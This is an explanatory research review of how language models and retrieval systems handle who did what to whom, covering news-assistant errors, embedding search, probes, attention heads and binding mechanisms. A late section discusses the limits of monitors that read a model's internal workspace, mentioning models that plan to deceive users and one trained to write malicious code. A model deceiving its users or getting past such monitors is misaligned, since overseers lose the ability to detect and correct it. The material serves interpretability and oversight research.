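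Automatic checkers are faster than annotators. A common type, the natural language inference model, labels a statement as supported by a passage, contradicted by it or neither. Role reversals may be difficult for such a model because they reuse the words of the source. Frias (2026) tested one in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, using rewritten instructions, some of which changed the meaning with a small edit such as "withhold" to "administer". On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.831 on the first set of texts but 0.533 on a set written separately. The edits did not swap people, so this is only indirect evidence about roles.

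*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) reports the types of error in summaries of whole books. Of the unfaithful statements, 95 percent added something that was not in the book, and 5 percent misstated something that was. Within that 5 percent, 54 percent were relation errors and 45 percent were entity errors, which is 2.7 percent and 2.25 percent of all the errors. If every role reversal fell into one of these two groups, role reversals would be less than 5 percent of the errors, and probably much less.

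That limit depends on the labels being right. A checker that can't find "Lee accused Dana" in the source might count it as an addition, which would put it in the larger group. The figures are also shares of errors, so they don't show how many summaries contain a role reversal. Summaries of trial articles may contain more role reversals than summaries of books, since trial articles often name several people with different roles in a few paragraphs.

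### Answers about the news

The best-known study of AI answers to news questions uses broader categories. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, published it with the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from the participating organisations judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, according to ASIS International. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the answer separated opinion from fact.

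EBU (2025) found at least one significant problem in 45 percent of the assistants' answers, and some problem, including minor ones, in 81 percent. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31 percent and major accuracy problems in 20 percent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. This was mainly due to sourcing, with significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with under 25 percent for every other assistant. The share of answers to the BBC's questions with significant problems fell from 51 percent in an earlier BBC study in February 2025 to 37 percent in the new one.

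The 20 percent of answers with major accuracy problems is the most relevant figure here, but it includes outdated information and invented details as well as any wrong roles. The 31 percent figure for sourcing problems includes one error that resembles a role reversal, in which an assistant attributes a false claim to a broadcaster that never made it. The EBU and BBC single this out as a concern for publishers, but the figure also includes answers with missing sources. Both percentages count answers rather than claims, so an answer that calls a witness the murderer could count the same as one with several outdated numbers.

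None of the following reports gives a rate for role reversals. The EBU and its members want to continue their research on a rolling basis, according to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the October 2025 figures, and added that 10 percent of people in a Reuters Institute survey now used chatbots for news. Other groups have started their own tests. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a series with *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reported on audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement.

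### When search ignores who did what

A search-based assistant can go wrong before the model reads anything. Many search systems use a text-embedding model, which turns each text into a single vector, and select the documents whose vectors are most similar to that of the query. They usually measure this with cosine similarity,

cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|)

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

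Many embedding models represent a text by averaging the vectors of its tokens, and an average doesn't depend on order. Each token's vector also depends on the words around it, so word order still has some effect, but it can be very small. Jina AI, a company that makes embedding models, measured a similarity of 0.9884 between "Flight from Berlin to Amsterdam" and "Flight from Amsterdam to Berlin". Another of its models gave 0.9457 for "Coffee tastes better than tea" and its reverse. A model that doesn't average still gave 0.9304 for a sentence and a scrambled version of it, so averaging isn't the only cause.

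High similarity between two opposite statements doesn't necessarily cause an error, since the correct document may still score slightly higher. Suppose a user asks for reports that Dana sued Lee, and the database has "Dana sued Lee" in one document and "Lee sued Dana" in another. If these documents score 0.93 and 0.95 respectively (illustrative numbers), the wrong one comes first.

Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, measured a similar error in embedding models. They converted sentences into graphs of who does what to whom, swapped two elements of each graph, and generated a new sentence from the result, so that "The snake bites the tiger" became "The tiger bites the snake". They then checked whether each model placed the original closer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence. Across 29 models, the models failed on 20.84 percent of the role swaps, while random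 guessing would have failed on about half. The test may leave out some of the subtler swaps, because it included only altered sentences that an automatic checker was over 90 percent sure contradicted the original.

In a harder test, reported in *When Direction Matters*, Wu and Zhang (2026) paired documents that state opposite versions of the same relation, such as A causing B and B causing A. They asked search models for each version in two different wordings. A model passed only if it ranked the right document first all four times, which random guessing would achieve in 6.25 percent of cases. Seven neural search models passed 1.5 percent of the time on average with tightly controlled texts, and 8.4 percent with more realistic ones. When the documents differed in an obvious detail, such as whether they were for teenagers or adults, the same models chose correctly both times in 98.6 percent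 of the controlled cases.

Why would a model do worse than chance? In the illustrative example, suppose the user now asks for reports that Lee sued Dana, and the scores are 0.92 for "Dana sued Lee" and 0.96 for "Lee sued Dana". The search gets this question right by 0.04, after getting the first one wrong by 0.02. Wu and Zhang split these margins into two parts:

margin for "Dana sued Lee" = *b* + *r* = −0.02

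margin for "Lee sued Dana" = −*b* + *r* = 0.04

Here *b* is the model's preference for one document whichever question the user asks, and *r* is its response to the direction of the question. Solving the equations gives *b* = −0.03 and *r* = 0.01. The model can answer both questions correctly only if *r* is larger than the absolute value of *b*, so here it responds to the direction but far too weakly. A model that always prefers the same document gets half of the single questions right but never both questions in a pair. In the four models that Wu and Zhang analysed, *r* was large enough in only 14 to 26 percent of the controlled cases.

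The vectors do seem to contain some information about roles. According to *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), a reconstruction from words and their roles can account for at least 93 percent of the variation in sentence vectors, even for nouns in roles that were absent from its training. However, the words alone may account for most of that variation. Frias provides better evidence that small edits can change the vectors enough to detect. When reversed and faithful sentences shared equally many words with the original, the two best of nine embedding setups separated them fairly well, scoring 0.79 to 0.90 on the same scale, where 0.5 is chance. But these edits again reversed an instruction's meaning rather than swapping people.

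Training an embedding model to notice roles can make it worse at ordinary search. Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) found in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* that adding near-identical sentences with different meanings to the training data lowered search quality by 8 to 9 percent in three small models and by 40 percent in a larger one. They suggest leaving the finer distinctions to a second model that compares the query and document word by word. Wu and Zhang also tested rerankers, which read the query and a document together. The best reranker passed 47 percent of the realistic cases, far more than the search models did.

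It isn't clear how often these failures lead to false statements about real people. If Dana sued Lee but Lee never sued Dana, a search will probably find reports of the real lawsuit whichever way the user asks, and the model can then read who sued whom. The risk is greater if they sued each other, or if one of the documents is wrong. In James Keene's case, Google's system was using search when it allegedly described him as a murderer, but no public evidence shows whether the search or the writing caused the error.

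Reusing old answers is riskier. Some systems use a semantic cache, which stores earlier answers and returns one when a new question is similar enough. Frias lists 0.8 as a typical similarity threshold, and all the reversed pairs that Jina AI measured scored well above that. A user who asks whether Dana sued Lee could therefore get the stored answer to whether Lee sued Dana, without a language model reading the new question.

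### What a role benchmark would need

A benchmark for role reversals should use events that would still be plausible with the roles exchanged. "Dana sued Lee" is suitable, but with "the judge sentenced Lee", a model could work out who sentenced whom without knowing anything about the case. The wrong options also need to include the event's other participants. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found that language models reacted less when two participants exchanged roles than when a new participant replaced one of them, and that GPT-2 Small didn't react to the exchanges. These models are old, but a test whose wrong options were all people outside the event would probably still be too easy.

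The benchmark should ask about each event from both sides, for example "Whom did Dana accuse?" and "Who accused Lee?" A model that guesses between the two names gets each question right half the time but both right only a quarter of the time. Asking both also reveals a model that always names the more famous person. When a model recalls an event from training, though, the reversal curse may let it answer only one of the two questions, so a scorer should not count a missing answer as a swap.

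Researchers need to balance names across roles. This is easy with invented documents, since they can write one version in which Dana accuses Lee and another in which Lee accuses Dana. For real events, they can instead choose cases so that the better-known person is the accuser in half and the accused in the other half. Running the real cases with and without an accurate article would then show how much the article helps.

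A test that doesn't control for wording may measure only how much the wording changed, because people usually reverse a statement by changing a word or two but paraphrase it by changing most of the words. When Frias simulated such a test, 13 of 18 comparisons scored exactly 0, meaning every reversal was closer to the original than every faithful paraphrase. With the wording balanced, the same embedding setups scored from 0.44 to 0.815. A role benchmark therefore needs true and reversed statements in both similar and different wording.

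Finally, it should record what kind of wrong answer the model gives. If the question is who defrauded Kim, and the culprit was Lee, the scoring could look like this:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Lee did | Correct |
| Dana did, and Lee reported it | Role reversal, full swap |
| Ravi, who covered the trial, did | Role reversal, one-sided |
| A different Lee, a dentist in another town, did | Entity conflation |
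| Somebody with no connection to the case did | Other wrong name |
| The model declines to answer | Refusal |

Refusals need their own row because counting them with the answers can make the error rate look too low. If a model refuses 500 of 1,000 questions and reverses the roles in 10, the rate is 1 percent of the questions but 2 percent of the answers. The benchmark would also need roughly 1,500 answers to estimate a rate of about 1 percent to within half a percentage point. Each answer should be about a different event, since a model that has one person's role wrong will probably repeat the error in every question about the same event.

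## Do language models represent who did what to whom?

Language models do represent who did what to whom, at least in short sentences that they have just read. But roles seem to take up less of a model's representation of a sentence than grammar and wording do, and the most accurate probes have worked only on nouns that were in their training data. The evidence comes from sentences such as "the lawyer saved the author", which test a very simple form of recall from context. Nobody seems to have run the same tests on what a model recalls from training about a real person, such as Brian Hood.

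### Concepts with and without roles

A model could represent the concepts in a sentence without representing who has which role. Suppose it had one vector for Dana, one for Lee and one for accusing, and represented a sentence by adding them up. "Dana accused Lee" and "Lee accused Dana" would then have the same vector, because the order of addition makes no difference. Researchers call this a bag of concepts. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky described an alternative, the tensor product. Each person (the "filler") and each role has a vector, and the model multiplies each filler by its role before adding:

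*h* = *f*(Dana) ⊗ *r*(accuser) + *f*(Lee) ⊗ *r*(accused)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in the first vector by every number in the second, which produces a grid. If Dana and the accuser role both have the vector (1, 0), and Lee and the accused role both have (0, 1), then "Dana accused Lee" produces a grid with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). "Lee accused Dana" produces the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Adding the two people's vectors without roles would give (1, 1) for both sentences. Multiplying the grid by the accuser role's vector gives the vector of the person who made the accusation, so later layers could recover that person.

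In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, a tensor-product formula accounted for over 60 percent of the variation in sentence vectors from three language models, including Qwen3-8B. But every sentence had the form "the actor will see the chef", so the subject was always the agent. The fit therefore can't show whether the models represent the agent or only the grammatical subject.

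### Roles compared with grammar and wording

Denning and colleagues separated the two by changing roles and grammar independently. They wrote 94 simple sentences and made four versions of each.

| Version of "The lawyer saved the author" | Roles | Grammar | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attorney rescued the writer. | Same | Active | Near-synonyms |
| The author was saved by the lawyer. | Same | Passive | Same |
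| The author saved the lawyer. | Swapped | Active | Same |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer. | Swapped | Passive | Near-synonyms |

They then measured the cosine similarity between each version and the original in BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the largest at 8 billion parameters. In all four, "The author saved the lawyer" was closer to the original than the passive sentence that describes the original event. It was even closer than "The attorney rescued the writer", which keeps the original's roles and grammar, so word choice also affected similarity more than roles did.

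People showed the opposite pattern when Denning and colleagues asked 120 of them to rate pairs of sentences for similarity from 1 to 100. They rated the passive version as far more similar to the original than the role-swapped version, which they rated about as low as the version in which everything had changed.

The models may still have represented the roles despite this result, because cosine similarity depends on everything in a vector. Suppose, for illustration, that the roles account for 2 percent of a vector's squared length and the choice between active and passive for 10 percent. Flipping the sign of the role part gives a similarity of 1 − 2 × 0.02 = 0.96 to the original, while flipping the active/passive part gives 1 − 2 × 0.10 = 0.80. The role-swapped sentence is then closer to the original than the sentence that changes only between active and passive, yet a probe trained to read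 the role part could still identify the agent every time.

Denning and colleagues looked for such a hidden signal in a second experiment with 1,200 sentences. They used 12 constructions, from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man", and wrote each with the roles assigned both ways. The variety matters because with only simple active and passive sentences, a classifier could succeed by checking the order of the nouns and looking for the word "by". They trained classifiers on ten constructions to decide whether two sentences assigned the roles in the same way, then tested them on the other two constructions.

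Most of these classifiers scored below 0.6, where chance is 0.5. The best used the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small, but its accuracy ranged from 0.32 to 0.995 depending on which two constructions were tested. That looks more like a rule that works for some constructions than a general representation of roles.

### Attention heads that track the agent

The attention heads gave a clearer result. Denning and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on each BERT head's attention weights, and the best head scored 0.79. Its accuracy hardly changed when the two sentences differed more in grammar. In this head, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, mostly regardless of which was the grammatical subject.

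They tested heads only in BERT, which reads a whole sentence at once, because the method needed attention from earlier words to later ones. Chat models read from left to right and lack this kind of attention. The researchers also didn't alter the head, so they couldn't tell whether BERT relies on it.

There was already some reason to think that a model might find the roles and then not use them. In *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles*, Lee, Nair and Feldman (2024) compared phrases such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served". A model that uses the roles should find "served" less likely in the second. GPT-2 Small did not, although one of its heads put over half of the verb's attention on the correct subject in both versions, and less than a fifth on the object. RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, did much better.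 Probes on its middle layers could tell the plausible verbs from the implausible ones about 90 percent of the time, but this fell to about 70 percent in the final layers. These models are from 2019 or earlier, and the test also requires knowing that waitresses usually serve customers. (People's first brain responses to such verbs don't register the swap either.)

A more recent intervention on GPT-2 Small shows that a head can track the right word without having much effect on the model's output. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, used sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", which a model might continue with "blooming" if it takes the flower as the subject or "made" if it takes the bed. They took four heads that normally attend from verbs to their subjects and made them attend only to the wrong noun. On a scale where 1 means that the model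 continues as if only the true subject were there, and 0 as if only the wrong noun were, its average score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, but it still preferred the true subject. Doing the same to four randomly chosen heads had a larger effect in 12 percent of simulations, so on this measure the subject-tracking heads did not clearly matter more than others.

This may be because the model has the same information elsewhere. In *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas traced which parts of several models affect how they handle roles, and attributed 89 to 92 percent of the effect to just 28 components. This is consistent with Timkey and Linzen, because the components that matter for roles may not be the heads whose attention visibly follows the subject.

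### Learning roles from text alone

Models can learn something about roles just by predicting text. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four small models on Wikipedia articles and tested them with questions about single sentences, such as "Who took a walk?" for "The dog took a long walk in the park". They scored the overlap between the words the model picked and the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100.

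They compared three conditions. In the untrained condition, the transformer layers had random weights. In the frozen condition, the layers kept the weights learned from Wikipedia, and a linear probe learned to find the answers. In the fine-tuned condition, the whole model was trained on the task.

| Size of transformer layers | Untrained | Frozen | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million parameters | 24.2 | 36.4 | 44.6 |
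| 3.2 million | 25.3 | 39.6 | 53.3 |
| 18.9 million | 25.5 | 43.6 | 63.8 |
| 56.7 million | 26.1 | 44.7 | 65.8 |

Training on Wikipedia accounts for 47 percent of the largest model's improvement over an untrained model, calculated as (44.7 − 26.1) / (65.8 − 26.1), and 60 percent of the smallest model's. The share is lower for larger models because fine-tuning helps them more, not because they learn less from Wikipedia.

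In the frozen condition, Griffiths and Musolesi still let the initial vector of each word change. They point out that a word's initial vector is the same in "the dog bit the child" and "the child bit the dog", so the roles must come from the layers above. But the new word vectors could have made the frozen layers more useful for the task. Stricter probes on untouched models scored only 10 to 26, though these used just 500 examples and the scores aren't comparable with those in the table. Some of the questions asked where or when something happened, so the scores don't measure agents and patients alone.

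The biggest limitation is size, because even the largest of these models is hundreds of times smaller than Qwen3.6-27B. How models store roles may also change with size. Griffiths and Musolesi found individual neurons that responded mainly to agents. Switching them off hurt performance in the small models but not in the large ones, where those neurons seemed to interfere with the task. Spaulding and colleagues asked GPT-4o and other large models directly about agents and patients. The models' answers showed consistent knowledge of events but were worse than human annotators' answers.

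### The verbalizable workspace

A probe may extract a role that the model cannot readily put into words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe a small part of the residual stream that contains the concepts a model can readily put into words. They call it a workspace by analogy with a theory of human consciousness, and studied it mainly in Anthropic's Claude models.

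They read the workspace with a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. To build it, they measured how a small change to a vector in one layer affects the final-layer vectors at the same token and later ones. They averaged this over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix *J*. The lens then gives every word in the vocabulary (strictly, every token) a score:

scores = *W* · norm(*J* · *h*)

Here *h* is the vector in the residual stream, "norm" rescales the result, and *W* is the matrix the model uses to turn its final vector into scores for the next token. A high score for a word means that *h* tends to make the model say that word at some point, not necessarily next. Each word therefore has its own direction in the stream. The workspace part of a vector is the closest approximation to that vector that can be built from a few of these directions, usually 25 or fewer.

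The workspace part accounts for only about 6 to 7 percent of the variation in the model's vector for a concept, but it has a large effect on what the model says. Gurnee and colleagues asked a model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced the workspace part of that concept with another's. The new concept reached the model's top five answers in 59 percent of trials, compared with 5 percent when they replaced the other 93 percent or so of the concept instead. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports successfully replicating the core claims on Qwen3.6-27B.

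The lens produces a list of words but doesn't show how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "spider", "legs" and "eight", and say that the model may well organise its workspace in ways the lens can't detect. Dawlah and colleagues set out to test whether the workspace includes roles.

They wrote 2,400 sentences using three pairs of nouns (doctor and nurse, teacher and student, driver and passenger) and four kinds of construction. Each group of four sentences covered every combination of a target noun's role (agent or patient) and position (first or second), so a probe couldn't succeed by learning that the first noun is the agent. They tested Qwen3.6-27B and two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

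A linear probe on the whole residual stream at the end of the sentence identified the target's role with an accuracy of 0.975 to 0.989, but a probe on the workspace part reached only 0.573 to 0.587. A small part of the stream might be expected to carry little signal, so Dawlah and colleagues also probed a random slice with the same number of dimensions. Its accuracy was 0.589 to 0.643, slightly higher than the workspace's in every model. When they removed the workspace part and probed what was left, accuracy was still at least 0.949. The role information was therefore almost entirely outside the part of the stream that the lens reads. The lens did pick up words about grammar, such as "Passive" and "noun" in the larger Gemma model.

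They found the same pattern in that model using the R-lens, a variant of the tool. Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) write in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* that the R-lens differs from the J-lens only in small changes to how the effects are traced back through the layers. The failure is therefore unlikely to be specific to one lens, but the two are similar enough that they could both miss the same information.

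The timing of the question may matter more. Dawlah and colleagues asked "Who treated someone?" only after the sentence, and a left-to-right model can't change its vectors for words it has already read. Gurnee and colleagues had found that the contents of a model's workspace depend on the task it is given before it reads. When a passage followed a question about when the events took place, "past" appeared in the workspace as the model read. When the model only had to continue the passage, "past" never appeared, although the continuation was correctly in the past tense. Asking for the agent before the sentence might therefore lead the model to put the roles in its workspace, but Dawlah and colleagues did not test this.

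### Having the role and giving the right answer

Qwen3.6-27B named the right person in only 79 percent of the sentences, even though the probe could read the role from its residual stream almost every time. The smaller Gemma model was right in 88 percent and the larger one in 99 percent. Of the three, only the larger Gemma model had been trained to follow instructions, which may explain part of the gap. The probe also had the advantage of training on the correct answers. Even so, the result suggests that a model can represent the roles in a sentence correctly and still reverse them when it answers.

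One of their worked examples shows how this might happen. They asked who treated someone, and compared the log-odds of the answers "doctor" and "lawyer". Positive numbers mean "doctor" was the more likely answer.

| Sentence | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | −2.38 |

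All four answers are correct, but the model is much less confident when the lawyer is the agent. The four numbers average about 3.4, which measures the model's preference for "doctor" regardless of the sentence, presumably because doctors usually do the treating. The roles in the sentence shift the number by about 5.1 in either direction. If that effect were half as large, the model would answer "doctor" all four times and reverse the roles in the last two sentences.

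### Nouns that the probe has not seen

The high scores come from probes that Dawlah and colleagues trained and tested on the same pairs of nouns. When they trained a probe on two pairs and tested it on the third, it did much worse.

| What the probe read | Same nouns, end of sentence | New nouns, end of sentence | New nouns, at the noun itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole residual stream | 0.975–0.989 | 0.283 | 0.594–0.644 |
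| Workspace part | 0.573–0.587 | 0.320 | 0.510–0.524 |
| Everything except the workspace | 0.949–0.984 | 0.281 | 0.603–0.626 |
| Random slice of the same size | 0.589–0.643 | Below 0.5 | 0.575–0.713 |

An accuracy of 0.283 is much worse than guessing, so the probe systematically gave the wrong role. Dawlah and colleagues attribute this to their test setup, since the same thing happened with every part of the stream.

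Smolensky's theory suggests one way it could happen. At the end of a sentence, the vector has to cover both people, so a probe trained on doctors and nurses learns to tell "doctor as agent, nurse as patient" from the reverse. If the model uses tensor products, the probe's response to a sentence about a driver and a passenger is proportional to

(*f*(doctor) − *f*(nurse)) · (*f*(driver) − *f*(passenger))

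This number depends on what the nouns mean, not on who did what. If it is close to zero, the probe does no better than chance, and if it is negative, the probe reverses the roles even though the model represents them correctly.

At the noun itself, the probe's task is easier because it only has to classify whether that noun is the agent. Its accuracy on new nouns was 0.594 to 0.644, which is low partly because it probably couldn't have scored much above 0.75. The target noun came first in half the sentences, and a left-to-right model processes that noun before the verb. When a sentence begins "The doctor", nothing yet shows whether "treated" or "was treated" will follow, so the probe could do little better than chance on those sentences.

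Some of this success may come from simpler cues, though. In "The lawyer was treated by the doctor", the word "by" just before "the doctor" marks the doctor as the one acting, so the probe may have learned to detect "by". The scores are also rough because there were only three pairs of nouns. A random slice of Qwen's stream scored 0.713, well above the whole stream's 0.594, even though the whole stream contains that slice.

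The results at the end of the sentence fit the idea that role information is tied to particular words, but those at the noun suggest that nouns also share a weaker signal. The best attention head in BERT also points to a shared signal, since it tracked agents in constructions that were missing from the classifier's training. However, Denning and colleagues didn't hold out any nouns, so their test doesn't show whether the head would work equally well for new nouns. A probe trained on many more nouns might find a stronger shared signal.

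The evidence that roles are weak compared with grammar and wording is more limited, because it comes from similarity comparisons by Denning and colleagues, who tested no models newer than 2023. Dawlah and colleagues tested newer models, but they measured how accurately a probe could read the roles, not how much of the vector the roles take up. Still, the doctor and lawyer example suggests that roles continue to compete with what a model expects from the words alone.

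### Does the model use what the probes find?

Dawlah and colleagues shifted Gemma-3-12B's answers by pushing its residual stream along a role direction, but the push might only have made the model say "doctor" more often. To check, they measured whether it changed the gap between the model's answers to sentences where the doctor performed the action and sentences where the doctor was acted on. It did, but no more than a push along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. In the larger Gemma model, the strongest pushes widened the gap by an average of 0.18 along the original direction and 0.22 along the absent person's.

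This result is hard to interpret because the researchers' check on their method failed. They replaced one person's workspace component with another's, for example changing "doctor" to "nurse", which should have made the model more likely to name the nurse. They required the probability to rise by at least 0.05, but it rose by at most 0.0048. The role directions may have nothing to do with how the models assign roles, or the edits may have been too weak to show a connection. Gurnee and colleagues had much more success with similar swaps, but they changed every token in the prompt, while Dawlah and colleagues changed one token in one layer.

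They also tried removing the workspace by deleting the ten most active lens directions at one token. They then asked the models who did what and which person matched a description of a profession. If only the answers about who did what get worse, the workspace matters for roles in particular.

This happened in one model, the larger Gemma. The deletion at the noun lowered its accuracy on roles from 99 to 74 percent, but it still answered 92 percent of the profession questions correctly. Deleting random directions had almost no effect on roles. The result held with all three versions of the lens, so it is fairly solid for this model. It seems to conflict with the probe's failure to read roles from the workspace, but the model might need the workspace to keep track of the people involved without storing their roles there.

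Qwen showed no such damage. The result for the smaller Gemma model is less clear than "one model in three" suggests. Its accuracy on roles fell from 88 to 74 percent, but its answers about professions also got worse, so the damage may have been general. The larger Gemma model is the only one with instruction training, and nobody has separated the effect of that training from that of size.

### "The model plans to deceive the user"

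Dawlah and colleagues chose their question because it matters for monitoring AI systems. A monitor that reads the workspace might find "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive". These words fit equally well whether the model plans to deceive its user, which is dangerous, or has noticed that the user plans to deceive it, as its operators would want it to. Raising an alarm at these words would give a false alarm in the second case, but ignoring them would miss the first.

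The experiments don't directly show that a monitor would fail in this way. They used sentences about doctors and drivers that the researchers had written, whereas a plan to deceive would be the model's own and might be represented differently. The context may also make clear who the deceiver is. Gurnee and colleagues found "secretly" and "trick" in the workspace of a model trained to write malicious code, and the model was the only plausible culprit. They say they would not rely on the lens alone. They recommend using it to select transcripts for people to review, and a reviewer could often work out the roles from the text.

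A probe on the whole residual stream would have more information about roles, but one trained on doctors and nurses might misidentify the roles of models and users. Anyone checking a model's account of the bribery case in Australia would face the same problem, because the workspace could contain "Hood", "bribery" and "whistleblower" whether the model was about to describe Hood as the person who exposed the crime or the one who committed it.

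## How does a model keep people and their roles together while reading?

When a language model reads about several people, it seems to mark each person and that person's role or attribute with a shared internal tag. To answer a question, it looks for the attribute with the matching tag. Tags based on order become unreliable in the middle of a long list, where models depend more on matching words and on pointers to the answer. Nearly all the evidence comes from statements that pair a person with a thing, such as "Ann loves ale", and few experiments use statements in which one person acts on another, such as "Dana accused Lee".

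### Binding identifiers

Suppose a text reads "Dana is the accuser. Lee is the accused." To answer questions about it, a model has to link Dana to "accuser" and Lee to "accused". Researchers call this binding. The model's weights can't contain these links because this Dana and this Lee weren't in the training data, so the model has to form the links in its activations as it reads.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, which they call a binding ID, and adds it to the vectors of both members. On their account, the vectors for the Dana text would be:

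*h*(Dana) = *f*(Dana) + *b*₁

*h*(accuser) = *g*(accuser) + *c*₁

*h*(Lee) = *f*(Lee) + *b*₂

*h*(accused) = *g*(accused) + *c*₂

Here *f* and *g* represent the content, *f* for who the person is and *g* for what the attribute means. Each tag has one form for people (*b*) and another for attributes (*c*), and the model treats *b*₁ and *c*₁ as a pair. When someone asks about Lee, the model finds *b*₂ at "Lee" and looks for the attribute with *c*₂.

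If this account is right, swapping the tags should swap the answers. Suppose a researcher subtracts *c*₁ from the vector at "accuser" and adds *c*₂, then does the opposite at "accused":

*h*(accuser) = *g*(accuser) + *c*₂

*h*(accused) = *g*(accused) + *c*₁

The text has not changed, but the model should now answer that Lee accused Dana, which would be a full role reversal produced on purpose.

Feng and Steinhardt ran this experiment with countries instead of roles. Each text placed two people in the capitals of two countries, for example Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, and they asked a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters which city each person lived in. To find the difference between two tags, they subtracted the average vector of the first country over 500 texts from that of the second, so that the countries themselves cancelled out. The table shows how often the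 model still gave the answer the text supports.

| Change to the vectors | Asked about the first person | Asked about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length to the countries | 0.98 | 1.00 |

Swapping one set of tags reversed almost every answer, and swapping both sets restored them. Random vectors had almost no effect, so the result depends on these particular directions, not on the size of the change.

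The tags also seem fairly general. In texts with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with tags from a different task. With tags from a task about coloured shapes, the model answered 71 percent of the questions about capitals correctly, compared with 31 percent for random vectors. With tags from a task whose attributes were several tokens long, it answered only 47 percent correctly, so the result may not hold as well for ordinary prose, where a person's role often takes a whole phrase to describe. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

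Two tags can also be too similar. When Feng and Steinhardt moved one pair's tag close to the other's, accuracy fell to about 50 percent, the same as guessing between the two. A model could therefore confuse two people because their tags are hard to tell apart, even if it has lost no information about who they are.

### Position, words and pointers

The tag a person gets may depend on when the text introduces them. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that part of a model's activations mainly records the order in which a text introduces people and things, and that changing this part changes how the model binds them. In another of Feng and Steinhardt's results, swapping the position codes of two people's vectors, so that each appeared to stand in the other's place, hardly affected the answers. The two findings are compatible, because the model could assign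 tags by order as it reads and then store them in the vectors, where later changes to the position codes wouldn't affect them.

A serial number would be enough for two or three people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested longer lists, with up to 20 clauses such as "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam", and found that models retrieve answers in three ways:

- Positional retrieval uses the number of the clause that the question is about and returns what is in that clause.
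- Lexical retrieval uses a word in the question, such as "Ann", and returns the word that goes with it.
- Reflexive retrieval uses a pointer that leads straight to the answer's place in the text.

These models need the pointer because they read from left to right. In "Tim loves tea", the vector at "tea" can include information about Tim, but the vector at "Tim" can't include information about tea. To answer "What does Tim love?", the model can search for a vector that contains information about Tim and find "tea". The same kind of search fails for "Who loves tea?", because the vector at "Tim" lacks that information. Instead, the model copies a pointer from "Tim" to "tea" while reading. The word "tea" in the question then picks up the pointer, and the model follows it back to "Tim".

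In normal use, all three methods lead to the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave a model two texts to make the methods lead to different answers.

| | Text | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. | What does Tim love? | Tea |
| Altered | Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. | What does Ann love? | Pie |

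They took the vector at the last token of the altered prompt and put it at the same position in the original prompt, in the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the model uses from that vector. If the model uses the clause number, which is two, it should answer "jam", because Joe's jam is in the original's second clause. If it uses the word "Ann", it should answer "ale". If it uses the pointer to "pie", it should answer "pie". If it uses nothing from the vector, it should still answer "tea".

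The answer "pie" is ambiguous, since the vector might already contain the answer itself rather than a pointer to it. To check, Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced "pie" in the altered text with "cod", a word that doesn't appear in the original. The model did not answer "cod", as expected if the vector held a pointer to a word missing from the original. When they moved the vector one layer later, after the model had retrieved the answer, the model did answer "cod".

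Blocking attention between words gave further evidence. For questions like "Who loves tea?", accuracy fell to 6 percent when "tea" in the question could not attend to "tea" in the text. For questions about a later word in the clause, accuracy was still 90 percent when the question word could not attend to any name or thing in the text. The model can start lexical retrieval from the question word alone, but it has to get the pointer from the text.

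### Why the middle of a list is difficult

With 20 clauses, position almost entirely determined the answer when the copied vector indicated the first or last clause. When it indicated a middle clause, position accounted for only about 20 percent of the answers, and the models relied mostly on the other two methods. They used the pointer more when the answer was the first word of its clause, and the matching word more when the answer was the last. The same pattern appeared in nine open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

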